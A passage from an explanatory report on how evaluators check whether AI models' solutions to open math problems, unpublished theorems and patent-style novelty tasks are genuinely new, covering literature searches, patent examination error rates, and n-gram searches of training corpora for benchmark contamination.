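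Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs for the three solutions that turned out to be in print, to make sure it hadn't copied them from a source during the run. They acknowledge that this can't rule out "subconscious plagiarism", their term for the model reproducing solutions it absorbed in training.

Sometimes a model's answer is itself evidence against copying. In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method for finding a function's minimum by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper proved that the curve of successive function values is convex if the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how fast the slope can change. A second version raised this limit to 1.75/L, the best possible. GPT-5 Pro reached 1.5/L with a different proof. Bubeck argued that the paper was too recent to be in the training data and checked that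 the model had not searched the web. The weaker result also suggests that GPT-5 Pro did not copy the second version, since a copied answer would probably have given 1.75/L.

### A careful negative search

The case of Erdős Problem 728 shows how to properly report a literature search that finds nothing. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto, a student at the University of Cambridge, used GPT-5.2 Pro to find an argument and Harmonic's Aristotle system to turn it into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that the gap can be of the order of log n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes this as the first Erdős problem widely accepted as having been solved by AI on its own.

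The problem's wording was vague, so the users of the site's forum had to agree on its meaning before searching the literature. They decided that Barreto's first proof, of 4 January, answered only one version of the question. A second proof, two days later, covered the version they had agreed on.

A forum user called KoishiChan then looked for an earlier solution and found none. This was a demanding check, because KoishiChan had often found published solutions to problems that people thought AI had solved first. Sothanaphan reports that the problem was solved "with no prior literature found as of the date of this writing" and adds that an earlier solution may still exist, since nobody can prove that it doesn't.

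Sothanaphan also describes the closest published results and how they differ from the new proof. The most important is a 2015 paper by Carl Pomerance, which proves that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides the binomial coefficient C(2n, n) for almost all n. The new proof uses similar methods but lets k grow with log n and replaces n + k with a binomial coefficient.

When forum users asked Pomerance about the AI's proof of problem 728, he replied that a modified version of his 2015 argument should give a similar result. He wrote it up within weeks, and his version was slightly stronger than the general theorem Sothanaphan had extracted from the AI's proof. The solution to problem 728 may well have been absent from the training data, but a closely related argument was already in print. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* still counts 728 among the problems that were really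 open, while noting that known methods were enough to solve it.

Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others now post on the site when an AI search for a solution finds nothing. Bubeck and colleagues call such a post a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in print. How strong this evidence is depends on the recall of the search, which an evaluator could test on obscure solutions that are already known. GPT-5's sweep in October 2025 probably missed most of the eight solutions that came to light after Aletheia's run, so finding nothing in that sweep would have been weak evidence that a solution was not in print.

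### Open problems as test items

Open problems are attractive test items because a model can't memorise a solution that doesn't exist. This argument is stronger for the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős than for Erdős problems in general. Bloom chose them from the 652 that were open in August 2026, taking only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had attracted a great deal of work over several decades. The unnoticed solutions that earlier searches found were mostly to obscure problems, and a famous problem is much less likely to have one.

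To solve an item, a model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program checks that the proof is valid and that the model hasn't altered the statement or assumed the result. The model has no network access, but it can consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. In their results from September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, raised its total to five. Its attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

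| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of a set of n positive whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a constant times 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | However slowly f(n) grows, some graph needs infinitely many colours although deleting f(n) links makes any n of its points two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n whole numbers have many different prime factors between them, a number that grows faster than log n | Proved | 4 of 4 |
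| 548 | A graph with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to (but not including) 2, there is a two-colourable graph such that n points can have about n^α links, and no more, without containing it | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and had probably been open the longest. The repeated solutions are also some evidence against recall, because a model that had stored one proof would be more likely to repeat it. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also used three.

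A solution to an open problem may still contain little that is new. The disproof of problem 74, for example, is elementary. It removes short loops from the graph a few at a time until two colours are enough, then puts the links back while controlling where it uses a third colour. Lean can't show how much of a solution is new. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the result is a new contribution to mathematics.

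Open problems also stop being suitable test items once someone publishes a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping every conjecture solved before a model's cutoff date and comparing models on the rest. For future models, that leaves at most 63 of the 68. This works only for public solutions, because a developer whose model has solved a problem could train its next model on the proof before anyone outside has seen it.

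A list of open problems needs regular maintenance. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems from many sources, records each problem's status. A review of an earlier version removed a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory, because the answer was already in the literature. It also moved four open problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026 to a separate set for testing whether models can rediscover known results. One was whether ζ(5), the sum of 1/n⁵ over all positive whole numbers n, is irrational.

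The same review found an error of the opposite kind. It removed another Kourovka question after an audit of the preprint that was supposed to solve it. The group constructed in the preprint had a symmetry that it apparently shouldn't have had. A search can therefore turn up a published solution that is wrong, and the problem may still be open.

### Theorems that their authors have not published

First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, takes its questions from the contributors' own research. The contributors have proved the answers but not published them, so the evaluator knows that each question can be answered and roughly how hard it is. The evaluator needs to show only that the answer hasn't reached the model some other way.

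In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. They had tested roughly 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI, and used a question only if the tests didn't reveal an existing answer they hadn't known about. The drawback was that Google kept the conversations for at least 3 days and OpenAI for at least 30, though the group had opted out of letting the companies train on the data.

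Three of the ten questions nevertheless had closely related material online. Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of a proof for the first question on his homepage. OpenAI's model found the note and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. The ninth question, from Joe Kileel, was a variant of a theorem in a paper he had co-written in 2024, with four-way arrays of numbers in place of three-way ones. For the tenth, a model found a faster method than that of Tammy Kolda, who had set the question. She later traced the method's main idea to a 2016 preprint.

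Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the models answered only the ninth and tenth questions correctly in the group's own tests. Both questions had a near match in the literature. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the models failed the first question even though a sketch was online. But an evaluator who counted both correct answers as solutions to wholly new problems would have overestimated the models.

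Kolda's discovery also shows why it helps to search again after seeing a solution. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, she recalls that two AI systems had given similar solutions without a citation, which made her suspect that the technique had been published. Using the solutions as a guide, she searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec", a phrase the question alone would not have suggested, and found the preprint.

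*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch of problems, which had stricter controls. Contributors had to supply a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in any public forum. They could discuss their problem with an AI system only through a service that kept no data. In April 2026 they used such a service to give their problems to several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes.

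The group dropped two candidate problems at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a result in the literature. For the other, a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and its author asked to withdraw the problem. The exact results were apparently unpublished in both cases, so a search for an exact match would not have ruled out either problem. The models in these trials solved none of the ten problems the group kept.

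The group then ran four systems on the ten problems, and about 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven basically right.

Problem 2 shows how much a near match can matter. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, had recently solved an old puzzle by proving that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to be twisted and joined into a Möbius band. For First Proof he asked for a proof of the same bound for strips made of triangles that can each change shape in certain ways. His published theorem doesn't apply to such strips. He expected a system would have to find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant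 and translate the argument.

Three of the four systems solved Problem 2, all by translating Schwartz's argument. One followed parts of his paper line by line without citing him, reusing his terms and even his labels for the sides of a figure. The fourth applied his theorem directly, which isn't valid here, and failed.

Schwartz had written in advance that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The problem and its solution were new, but the hardest idea was already in print. The copied labels don't show that the paper was in the training data, because the systems had some internet access and may have fetched it during the test.

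The same batch also produced better evidence of original work. Problem 5 asks whether a random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Its three authors took four to five weeks to solve it, and one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. The different method makes it unlikely that the authors' proof had leaked, though the system could still have adapted a published argument. Referees who know the field are best placed to notice this, and on Problem 1 they faulted two correct solutions for not citing similar published arguments.

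Each batch can serve as a test of new problems only once, because the group publishes the questions and answers when the test ends. The group planned a third batch, with a similar procedure, for August to October 2026.

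## Inventions compared with the patent record

Patent offices have been issuing something like the "soft certificates" of the Erdős problems site since the nineteenth century. An examiner searches for earlier descriptions of an invention, and if there are none to be found, the office treats it as new. Some offices publish figures on their mistakes, which makes patents useful for learning how often a careful professional search fails.

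### What counts as the same invention

A patent ends with numbered *claims*, each a single sentence listing the elements of the invention, such as its parts or steps. According to *2131 Anticipation*, a section of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) manual for examiners, a claim lacks novelty only if a single document in the *prior art* (roughly, everything public before the inventor applied) discloses every element. Lawyers say that such a document *anticipates* the claim. It has to arrange the elements as the claim does but need not use the same words, according to the annotated copy of the manual that the consultancy BlueIron IP publishes.

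Prior art can even include an element that no one had described. In an example from the USPTO's *Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018), a claim requires enough of the drug indomethacin to inhibit the body's prostaglandin production. An earlier document described using the drug to reduce inflammation. That document anticipates the claim because a second document shows that the drug reduces inflammation by inhibiting prostaglandins. The second document can be newer than the invention, since it only explains how the earlier treatment already worked.

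If no single document anticipates the claim, the examiner separately considers whether the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person, and may combine several documents to decide. European law calls this the question of inventive step.

In a hypothetical example, a patent claim covers a drinking vessel with a lid, a temperature sensor in its wall, and a light on the lid that changes colour when the drink cools below a set temperature. Two earlier documents in the example describe a hiker's flask and a travel mug.

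| Element of the claim | Hiker's flask | Travel mug |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking vessel | Flask for drinking soup | Drinking vessel |
| Lid | Screw cap | Lid |
| Temperature sensor in the wall | Thermistor between the inner and outer walls | Temperature sensor in the wall |
| Light on the lid | LED on the cap | Missing, because the light is on the handle |
| Colour change below a set temperature | LED turns from red to green as the soup cools past 55 °C | Colour change below a set temperature |

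Only the flask anticipates the claim, even though its description shares almost no words with the claim and most of the mug's description matches it word for word. An examiner might still reject the claim as obvious in light of the mug if any competent designer would have thought of moving the light to the lid.

The novelty test therefore counts only exact matches in content, and the mug is a near match. In an AI test, the mug would matter almost as much as the flask, because a model that had read about the mug would only have to move one light.

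A specific earlier example anticipates a broader patent claim, so a flask with a light that changes at 55 °C anticipates a claim to any set temperature. A document that describes a broad class, however, usually leaves its individual members new. According to BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 2131.02*, a general chemical formula anticipates a particular compound only if a chemist could "at once envisage" it, which requires the chemist to be able to draw or name every compound the formula covers. For an evaluator, a broad earlier result can undermine the claim that a test item is new just as much as a specific one. For example, the 1984 theorem on subharmonic functions settled Erdős's question about entire functions because it was more general.

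### How an examiner searches

The examiner first splits the claim into its elements and reads each one as broadly as its wording reasonably allows. "Light" includes an LED, and "drinking vessel" includes a flask.

Next, the examiner chooses codes from the classification scheme that the USPTO and the European Patent Office (EPO) jointly run to sort documents by subject. For the cup, an examiner would probably look under A47G (household and table equipment), A47J (kitchen equipment) and G01K (temperature measurement). An examiner who looked only under A47G might find the mug and miss the flask, because insulated flasks belong under A47J. The scheme also changes, and in 2025 the EPO had to reclassify 33,366 groups of related documents.

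Keyword searches can find patents under any classification code, but only if the examiner thinks of the right synonyms. A search for "cup" and "temperature sensor" would miss a flask with a thermistor. If the mug's patent cites the flask, or a later patent cites both, the examiner can follow the citations instead of guessing the words. At the EPO, an AI tool called PreSearch also suggests documents before the examiner begins. Two more examiners and a manager review the result.

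According to the EPO's quality report for 2025, the office's collection holds 376 million documents, of which 168 million are patent publications. Examiners can search the full text of only 44 million of the other 208 million. About a fifth of the office's search reports cited a potentially damaging Chinese, Japanese or Korean patent document that had no counterpart in English, French or German. An evaluator who searches only in English could easily miss such documents.

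The examiner records the results in a *search report*, which the office publishes. It lists the documents found, the claims they affect and the relevant passages. Under the EPO's guidelines, the examiner also gives each document a letter. An X, which the flask would get, means that the document defeats novelty or inventive step by itself. A Y means that it does so in combination with another document, and an A means that it is only background.

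In 2025, 83.0% of European Patent Office search reports cited at least one document that counted against a claim, and 16.2% cited only background documents. This doesn't mean that most of the inventions were old, because applicants often start with broader claims than they expect to keep. But it suggests that a test writer's confidence that an idea is new is weak evidence until someone has searched.

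### How often examiners miss something

The EPO has a separate audit unit that rechecks random samples of searches. In 2025 the auditors found a closer earlier document in 2.8% of them. The office chooses its sample sizes to keep the margin of error within 2.5 percentage points. The true rate is probably higher, since the auditors can miss documents too, especially ones outside the office's collection.

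When the prior is high, even 2.8% can leave real doubt about an empty search. If all of those misses came from searches that had found only background documents, about 17% of those searches (2.8 out of 16.2) would be wrong. That is close to a worst case, because some of the misses surely came from searches that had already found something damaging.

The auditors also check patents that the office is about to grant. In 6.6% of these, the examiners had misjudged novelty or inventive step, down from 9.5% in 2022. This figure includes cases where the examiners found the relevant documents but misread them, so it doesn't measure only search errors.

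There is less evidence on missed documents from outside the patent offices. *Automating the search for a patent's prior art with a full text similarity search* (2019) compared examiners' citations with the judgements of a patent attorney and a program that compares whole texts. For one application, the program's ranking would have revealed a relevant patent that the examiner had missed. One example isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but the study shows a problem with using examiners' citations to measure recall. Examiners can judge only the documents that their searches find, so the citations leave out any relevant documents that their keywords missed.

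Recall also depends on who searches and for how long. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) summarises research finding that more experienced American patent examiners cited less prior art and granted more patents. Promotion gave examiners less time for each case and raised their grant rate, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. An evaluator who reports finding no match should therefore say how long they searched.

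### Patents that somebody challenged

Competitors can ask an office or a court to cancel a patent, and they usually search harder than the examiner did. The table below shows the outcomes of such challenges. The American figures come from the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025), and the opposition figures come from Wilson Gunn's *Patent oppositions at the European Patent Office* (2025). The third row covers counterclaims at the Unified Patent Court, a European court that opened in 2023, and its figures come from Mondaq (2026).

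| Type of challenge | Patent lost entirely | Partly lost or amended | Fully upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reviews, fiscal 2025 (387 final decisions) | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| EPO oppositions, 2023 | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| Unified Patent Court counterclaims (56 rulings) | 30% | 29% | 41% |

(For the US, the columns refer to the claims that the board ruled on, which may not be all the claims in the patent.)

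The opposition results almost certainly don't hold for all European patents, though Wilson Gunn points out that about a third would be invalid if they did. Competitors opposed only 2.1% of granted patents in 2025, with rates from 0.5% in digital technology to 8.5% in food and agriculture. Opposition costs money, so a competitor picks patents that hinder its business and that it has good evidence against. Opposition therefore revokes about 0.8% of all granted patents (38% of 2.1%). The true share of invalid patents must be higher, because nobody pays to oppose an invalid patent that is also worthless, but how much higher can't be estimated from the opposition results.

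The rows probably differ largely because of who chose the patents. Challengers choose them in oppositions and American reviews. The court's counterclaims arise when a patent's owner sues, usually over a patent it expects to survive.

The American sample shrinks further because many petitions end before a final decision. Of 1,470 petitions that ended in fiscal 2025, the USPTO refused to review 644 and the parties settled 368. The USPTO has also changed its rules for accepting petitions, and in 2025 its director began using discretion to refuse more of them (IPWatchdog, *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%*, 2026). Between October 2025 and March 2026, refusals made up 52% of outcomes, and the share of final decisions that upheld every claim rose to 20% (USPTO, *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup*, 2026). That rise may have nothing to do with the quality of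 the original examinations.

Most of these patents were also invalidated for reasons other than an identical earlier invention. The American reviews cover obviousness as well as novelty, and an opponent in Europe can object that the owner added material after filing. When the EPO's appeal boards reviewed opposition decisions to keep a patent in 2025, they overturned 2.9% for lack of novelty and 9.9% for lack of inventive step. Missing an identical invention therefore seems to be much rarer than disagreeing about whether a similar one makes the patent obvious.

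### The same application at several offices

Inventors often apply for the same patent in several countries, so patent offices' decisions can be compared without waiting for someone to challenge a patent. A 2012 study by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, cited in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), followed 869 American applications for inventions that the EPO had rejected. The USPTO granted 525 of them (60%).

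Two patent offices may disagree because one made a mistake or because they apply different standards. *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) used matching applications at the European, American, Japanese, Korean and Chinese offices to separate the two causes. It estimated that fewer than 10% of each office's grants fell below that office's own standard. Japan had the largest share of mistaken grants, mainly because its standard was higher. In another version of the study, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster estimated that 2% to 6% of grants were mistaken, and found more mistakes in software and biotechnology than in older fields such as mechanical engineering.

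These estimates are far below the failure rates of challenged patents, and they cover far more ordinary patents. However, if all five offices missed the same obscure document, their decisions would agree and the method would not detect the error.

### AI tests built from patents

*Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) uses patent examiners' records to test whether AI models can judge novelty. The test has 3,658 claims from European applications on computing and communications. Half are original versions that an examiner rejected for lack of novelty, and half are the versions the patent office later granted. The model gets a claim and the closest earlier document, and has to find the passages that disclose each element, identify any new elements and decide whether the claim is new.

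The best language model reached 70.7% accuracy on the final decision. BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 75.2% after training on other claims from the same collection, even though it had no access to the earlier documents needed to tell whether a claim is new. It had apparently learned how applicants write when they narrow a claim, for instance by adding a clause that begins with "wherein". Knappich and colleagues had already balanced the two halves for length and deleted the reference numbers that applicants tend to add before grant, but other clues remained.

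The researchers then tested the language models on 278 claims that BERT had got wrong. Most did about as well as on the full test, so they probably weren't using the same clues as BERT. In another check, one of the smaller language models scored 61.4% with the earlier document and 53.7% without it, where guessing would give about 50%. If it had memorised the outcomes of these applications, it should have done much better than that without the document.

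Knappich and colleagues also looked for their test items in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. They searched for the first five words of each of 100 sampled claims and found none of the claims. They also searched for a stock phrase that appears in most of the examiners' opinions, and found it in only 58 documents, none of them an examiner's opinion. If the search works, probably less than 3% of all the claims are in that data. But the models they tested came from the Qwen family, whose training data is not public, and OLMo 2's data may cover only part of it. For models whose training data is not public, they recommend splitting the claims by date.

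Other benchmarks guard against different leaks. *Novel or Not?* (2026) gives an AI agent the claims as the applicant first filed them, because the granted version would reveal how the examination went. The agent then searches about a million patents and 52,000 papers for prior art. *PILOT-Bench* (2026) uses 18,000 decisions on appeals against examiners and splits the opinions so that the text given to a model doesn't reveal the ruling. With either benchmark, a model could still have read the whole public file in training.

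These benchmarks also reproduce the examiners' mistakes. *PEDANTIC* (2025) explains that datasets usually treat the documents that examiners cited against a claim as the right answers, and other citations or related patents as the wrong ones. An agent that found a better document than the examiner did would lose marks. In *QuantumNovelty* (2026), a panel of AI reviewers proposed earlier documents for 14 granted patents on quantum computing, and none of the documents matched the examiners' citations. The panel also rejected all 14 patents, and the developers traced the failure to three defects, which they then repaired. The mismatch in citations alone could have meant that the panel had found other relevant documents.

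### An idea can be public before its patent is

Patent text is common in general web training sets, and some of it is already packaged for machine learning. *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (2025) describes one such package, the Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset, which contains 4.5 million American applications from 2004 to 2018. An evaluator should therefore assume that a model has probably seen any patent published before its cutoff, even though the search of OLMo 2's data found no trace of 100 particular claims.

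A patent published after the model's cutoff may describe an invention that was already in print before it, because the same invention often appears in several publications. The EPO's 168 million patent publications belong to only 97 million families, each covering one invention, so a patent that is new in English may have appeared earlier in Japanese. An office also publishes the application first and the granted patent later, often with much of the same text. Offices usually keep an application secret for about 18 months from its first filing date, and the EPO takes an average of 36.5 months from filing to the decision to grant, which puts the grant about a year and a half after the application became public.

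A test that asks a model to complete a granted claim is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the grant may postdate the model's training cutoff even though most of the claim has been online for years. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Patent-MIA, a collection for testing membership inference that compares 5,000 Chinese patents published after 1 March 2024 with 5,000 published before 2023. If the newer group includes grants, some of their text may also be as old as the text in the other group.

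The idea can also become public outside patents. After filing, inventors can publish a paper or launch a product without harming that application, and many do so long before the patent office publishes anything. Some inventors never apply for a patent. Just over 28% of the EPO's search reports cite something other than a patent, and in wireless communication, video coding and similar fields, 28% cite documents on technical standards. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found the same problem in automated fact-checking, where claims published after a model's cutoff often rested on facts that were public before it. An invention's absence from the patent record is therefore weak evidence that a model never read about it.

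An evaluator can still use an examiner's search. Suppose an inventor applied in March 2025, the office published the application in September 2026, and a model's cutoff was June 2026. If the search report cites only background documents, the examiner found no single earlier disclosure of the invention, and the report lists the nearest matches. But the examiner searched for material from before March 2025, since later disclosures rarely affect whether the invention is new. The evaluator therefore has to search the 15 months up to the cutoff separately, starting with the inventors' own papers, talks and product announcements.

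## Searching the training text itself for matching word sequences

A patent archive or a chess database is only a substitute for the text that a model learned from. Some developers publish that text, and if an evaluator searches all of it, coverage is 1 by definition and the miss rate is 1 − recall. Recall can still be low, because a search for matching words misses most reworded copies.

In a typical search, the evaluator cuts a test item into n-grams, looks for each one in the training text, and counts the item as contaminated if enough of them turn up.

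### Finding a phrase in trillions of characters

Rereading the whole text for every phrase would take too long, so the evaluator first builds an index. The simplest suitable index is a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The first three columns below show the suffix array for "banana", with a dollar sign marking the end.

| Row | Text starting here | Position | Letter before it |
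|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | 7 | a |
| 2 | a$ | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana$ | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana$ | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana$ | 1 | $ |
| 6 | na$ | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana$ | 3 | a |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the sorted list. To find "ana", the computer looks at the middle row, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats this until it reaches rows 3 and 4. The phrase therefore occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2. Doubling the length of the text adds only one step, so a text of 46 trillion characters needs about 46 steps.

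But such an index takes up about six times as much space as the text. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more compact structure from genetics software, the *FM-index*, which takes up only 0.44 times as much space as the text. The FM-index stores the last column of the table in compressed form and keeps only one in every 32 positions.

The computer uses the FM-index to search for "ana" from its last letter to its first. Rows 2 to 4 start with "a", and the last column shows an "n" before two of them, so "na" occurs twice. Those two occurrences correspond to rows 6 and 7, the only rows that start with "n". The last column shows an "a" before both, so "ana" occurs twice. The computer can also rebuild the surrounding text by following the letters back like this, so the index doesn't need to store the original.

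Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one large computer. The text came from two public training sets, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and from three web crawls that Common Crawl made in early 2025. Counting how often a phrase appears takes less than half a second for phrases of up to 10 characters and up to 25 seconds for phrases of 1,000 characters.

### One question under three rules

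Xu and colleagues take the 50-character stretch starting at each word of a test item and calculate the share of these stretches that occur in the training text. They call an item *clean* if the share is below 20%, *suspicious* if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and *dirty* if it is 80% or more.

An invented example is the question "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls are left?" It is 85 characters long and contains eight 50-character stretches that start at the beginning of a word. The first is "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells", and the second starts at "baker" and ends with the 7 of "70".

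Developers have searched for matching sequences of different lengths. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words for GPT-3, according to *WINOWHAT* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI used 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3, according to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how many pieces of the baker question a search at each length would find in four possible copies. The last column counts words instead of tokens.

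| Copy in the training text | 50 characters | 13 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 11 of 11 |
| The baker sells 75 rolls | 2 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 11 |
| Each tray holds 9 rolls | 1 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 11 |
| Paraphrase | 0 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 11 |

The second and third copies each differ from the question by one digit, and a model could learn the method equally well from either. But under the 50-character rule, the question is suspicious when compared with the second copy (25% of stretches match) and clean when compared with the third (12.5%), only because the changed digit falls in six of the eight stretches in the second copy and in seven in the third.

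The paraphrase reads "After filling 12 trays with 8 rolls apiece, a baker sold 70 rolls. What number remained?" The answer is still 26, but the longest stretch of text the paraphrase shares with the original is 23 characters. A French translation would share little more than the numbers.

Shorter runs catch more of these copies but produce more false matches. For example, Xu and colleagues found the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense, among unrelated lines of conversation. It has only 28 characters, and people write it for many reasons.

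### How much of each benchmark turned up

Xu and colleagues searched for up to 1,000 items from each of 24 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for ten of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | January 2025 crawl | Next 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
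| OpenbookQA (school science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

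For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched the corpus (the collection of text) for the passages, not the questions about them. SQuAD had the highest figure, 40.1%, but its passages come from Wikipedia, so a match shows only that the corpus contains part of a Wikipedia article, which is unsurprising.

In most other cases the matches are more serious. Xu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the matching documents also gave the answer. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without any answer. In the January 2025 crawl, 58% appeared with the correct answer in that format and 30.2% without any answer.

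The low figures for code are consistent with the much higher ones from searches of code archives because the searches looked for different text. Riddell and colleagues searched the Pile for HumanEval's solutions, some of which other programmers had already written, while Xu and colleagues searched for its questions. Similarly, searching for a SWE-bench bug report doesn't show whether the training data contains the fix.

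The last two columns show how much one crawl can differ from the next. The share of dirty SQuAD passages went from 2.7% to 33.0%, so the January crawl can have held at most about 8% of the passages that were in the next one. If a developer had trained on the later crawl and an evaluator had searched the earlier one, the search would have missed at least 92% of them. A public corpus that only resembles the training data therefore brings the coverage problem straight back. (The fall for AIME 2024 means less, because the benchmark has 30 problems and the count went from three to one.)

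### Exact search compared with web search

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses the web as a substitute for the training data. Its tool sends a multiple-choice question and its answer to Google, and GPT-5 judges whether the results contain the item in the same or nearly the same words. This can catch small changes in wording that an exact search misses.

The tool was tested on 229 questions that people had looked up on four search engines, and its results matched theirs 71% of the time. When it flagged a question, it was correct 86% of the time, but its published scores imply that it missed about 44% of the questions that people had found. It missed them partly because Google gives software fewer results than it gives people.

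Balepur and colleagues also tried exact searches for the question text in six public corpora, including one behind the open model OLMo 2. The results matched the people's findings only 52% to 56% of the time, and flagging every question would have scored 54%. They conclude that their method is better at detecting whether a question is online. This doesn't show that it is better at detecting whether a question was in a model's training data, because the people recorded only what they could find on the web, and a page can disappear from the web but remain in a corpus.

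The results of the exact searches are also hard to believe. The accuracy and F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of each search together determine how many questions it flagged. For the Pile, that number is 219 out of 229, including 100 of the 106 questions that people had not found online. Xu and colleagues found no more than 13.2% of any benchmark's test items in the Pile. Differences between the two samples can hardly explain a rate of 96%, even though Balepur and colleagues deliberately included many questions that were online and drew them from the benchmarks' training sets, which may circulate more widely. The queries may instead have matched something shorter than the full question.

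An evaluator can guard against such errors by adding a few questions written the same day. If the search reports matches for those too, it is faulty.

### Completing text that is no longer in the training data

Even a flawless search for exact matches cannot rule out that the model learned the text some other way. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting text from a training set and retraining the model from scratch.

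The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Then they gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reproduced 151,598 sequences.

Next they removed those sequences from the training data. The weakest filter deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens. The stronger ones deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. Finally, they trained a new model on what was left and repeated the test. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

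| Shared run that triggered deletion | Training text kept | Deleted sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

After every exact copy was removed, the new model still completed about 60,000 of the deleted sequences word for word. The strictest filter reduced this to about 1,650 but removed almost a third of the training text. Results for the other model sizes were similar, except that the smallest model still completed 48% of the sequences under the weakest filter.

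To find out why, Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for passages similar to six of these sequences and found near duplicates of all six. One deleted sequence was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Another page quoted the same sentence with a few words left out and "wherein" split in two, so the exact filter did not remove it.

Other sequences came from templates. Thousands of pages on a study-guide site have the same citation with a different book title, so a model can learn the citation from the other pages and copy the title from the prompt. Duplicates of this kind usually share a long run of words, but if the changing words come often enough, they share only shorter runs.

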